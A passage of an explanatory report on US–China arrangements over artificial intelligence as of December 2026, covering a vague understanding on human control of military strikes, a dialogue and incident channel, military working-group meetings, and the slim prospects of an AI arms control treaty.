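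This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the new one is vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. The second reading would permit weapons that choose their own targets once a commander had ordered the operation to begin. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. Checking would be difficult because an outside observer could not easily tell an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends from one who considers each recommendation.

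| Arrangement | What had happened by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI dialogue | Negotiators held one round in September. The next was due on 27 November, but there is no public sign that it took place. |
| Incident channel | The leaders agreed to it in September. There is no published definition of an incident and no public sign that the channel is working. |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent said he expected it. Neither side has published any results. |
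| Human control of military decisions | Bessent described it on television. There is no joint text. |

The date of the second round comes from United Daily News in Taiwan, which reported that officials were preparing the round through the trade talks. The governments may have met in private or postponed the round.

American and Chinese military officers have been meeting more regularly, though not about AI. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The second group belongs to a 1998 agreement and reviews whether both sides have followed existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The AI channel has no such rules yet. Progress can be slow even with this experience,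 and the two militaries had still not finished a new memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Neither president has publicly asked for a limit on frontier development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Kratsios's objection is to international bodies such as the UN and doesn't rule out a limit that the United States negotiates with China alone. However, Kyle Chan,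 a Brookings Institution fellow, told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
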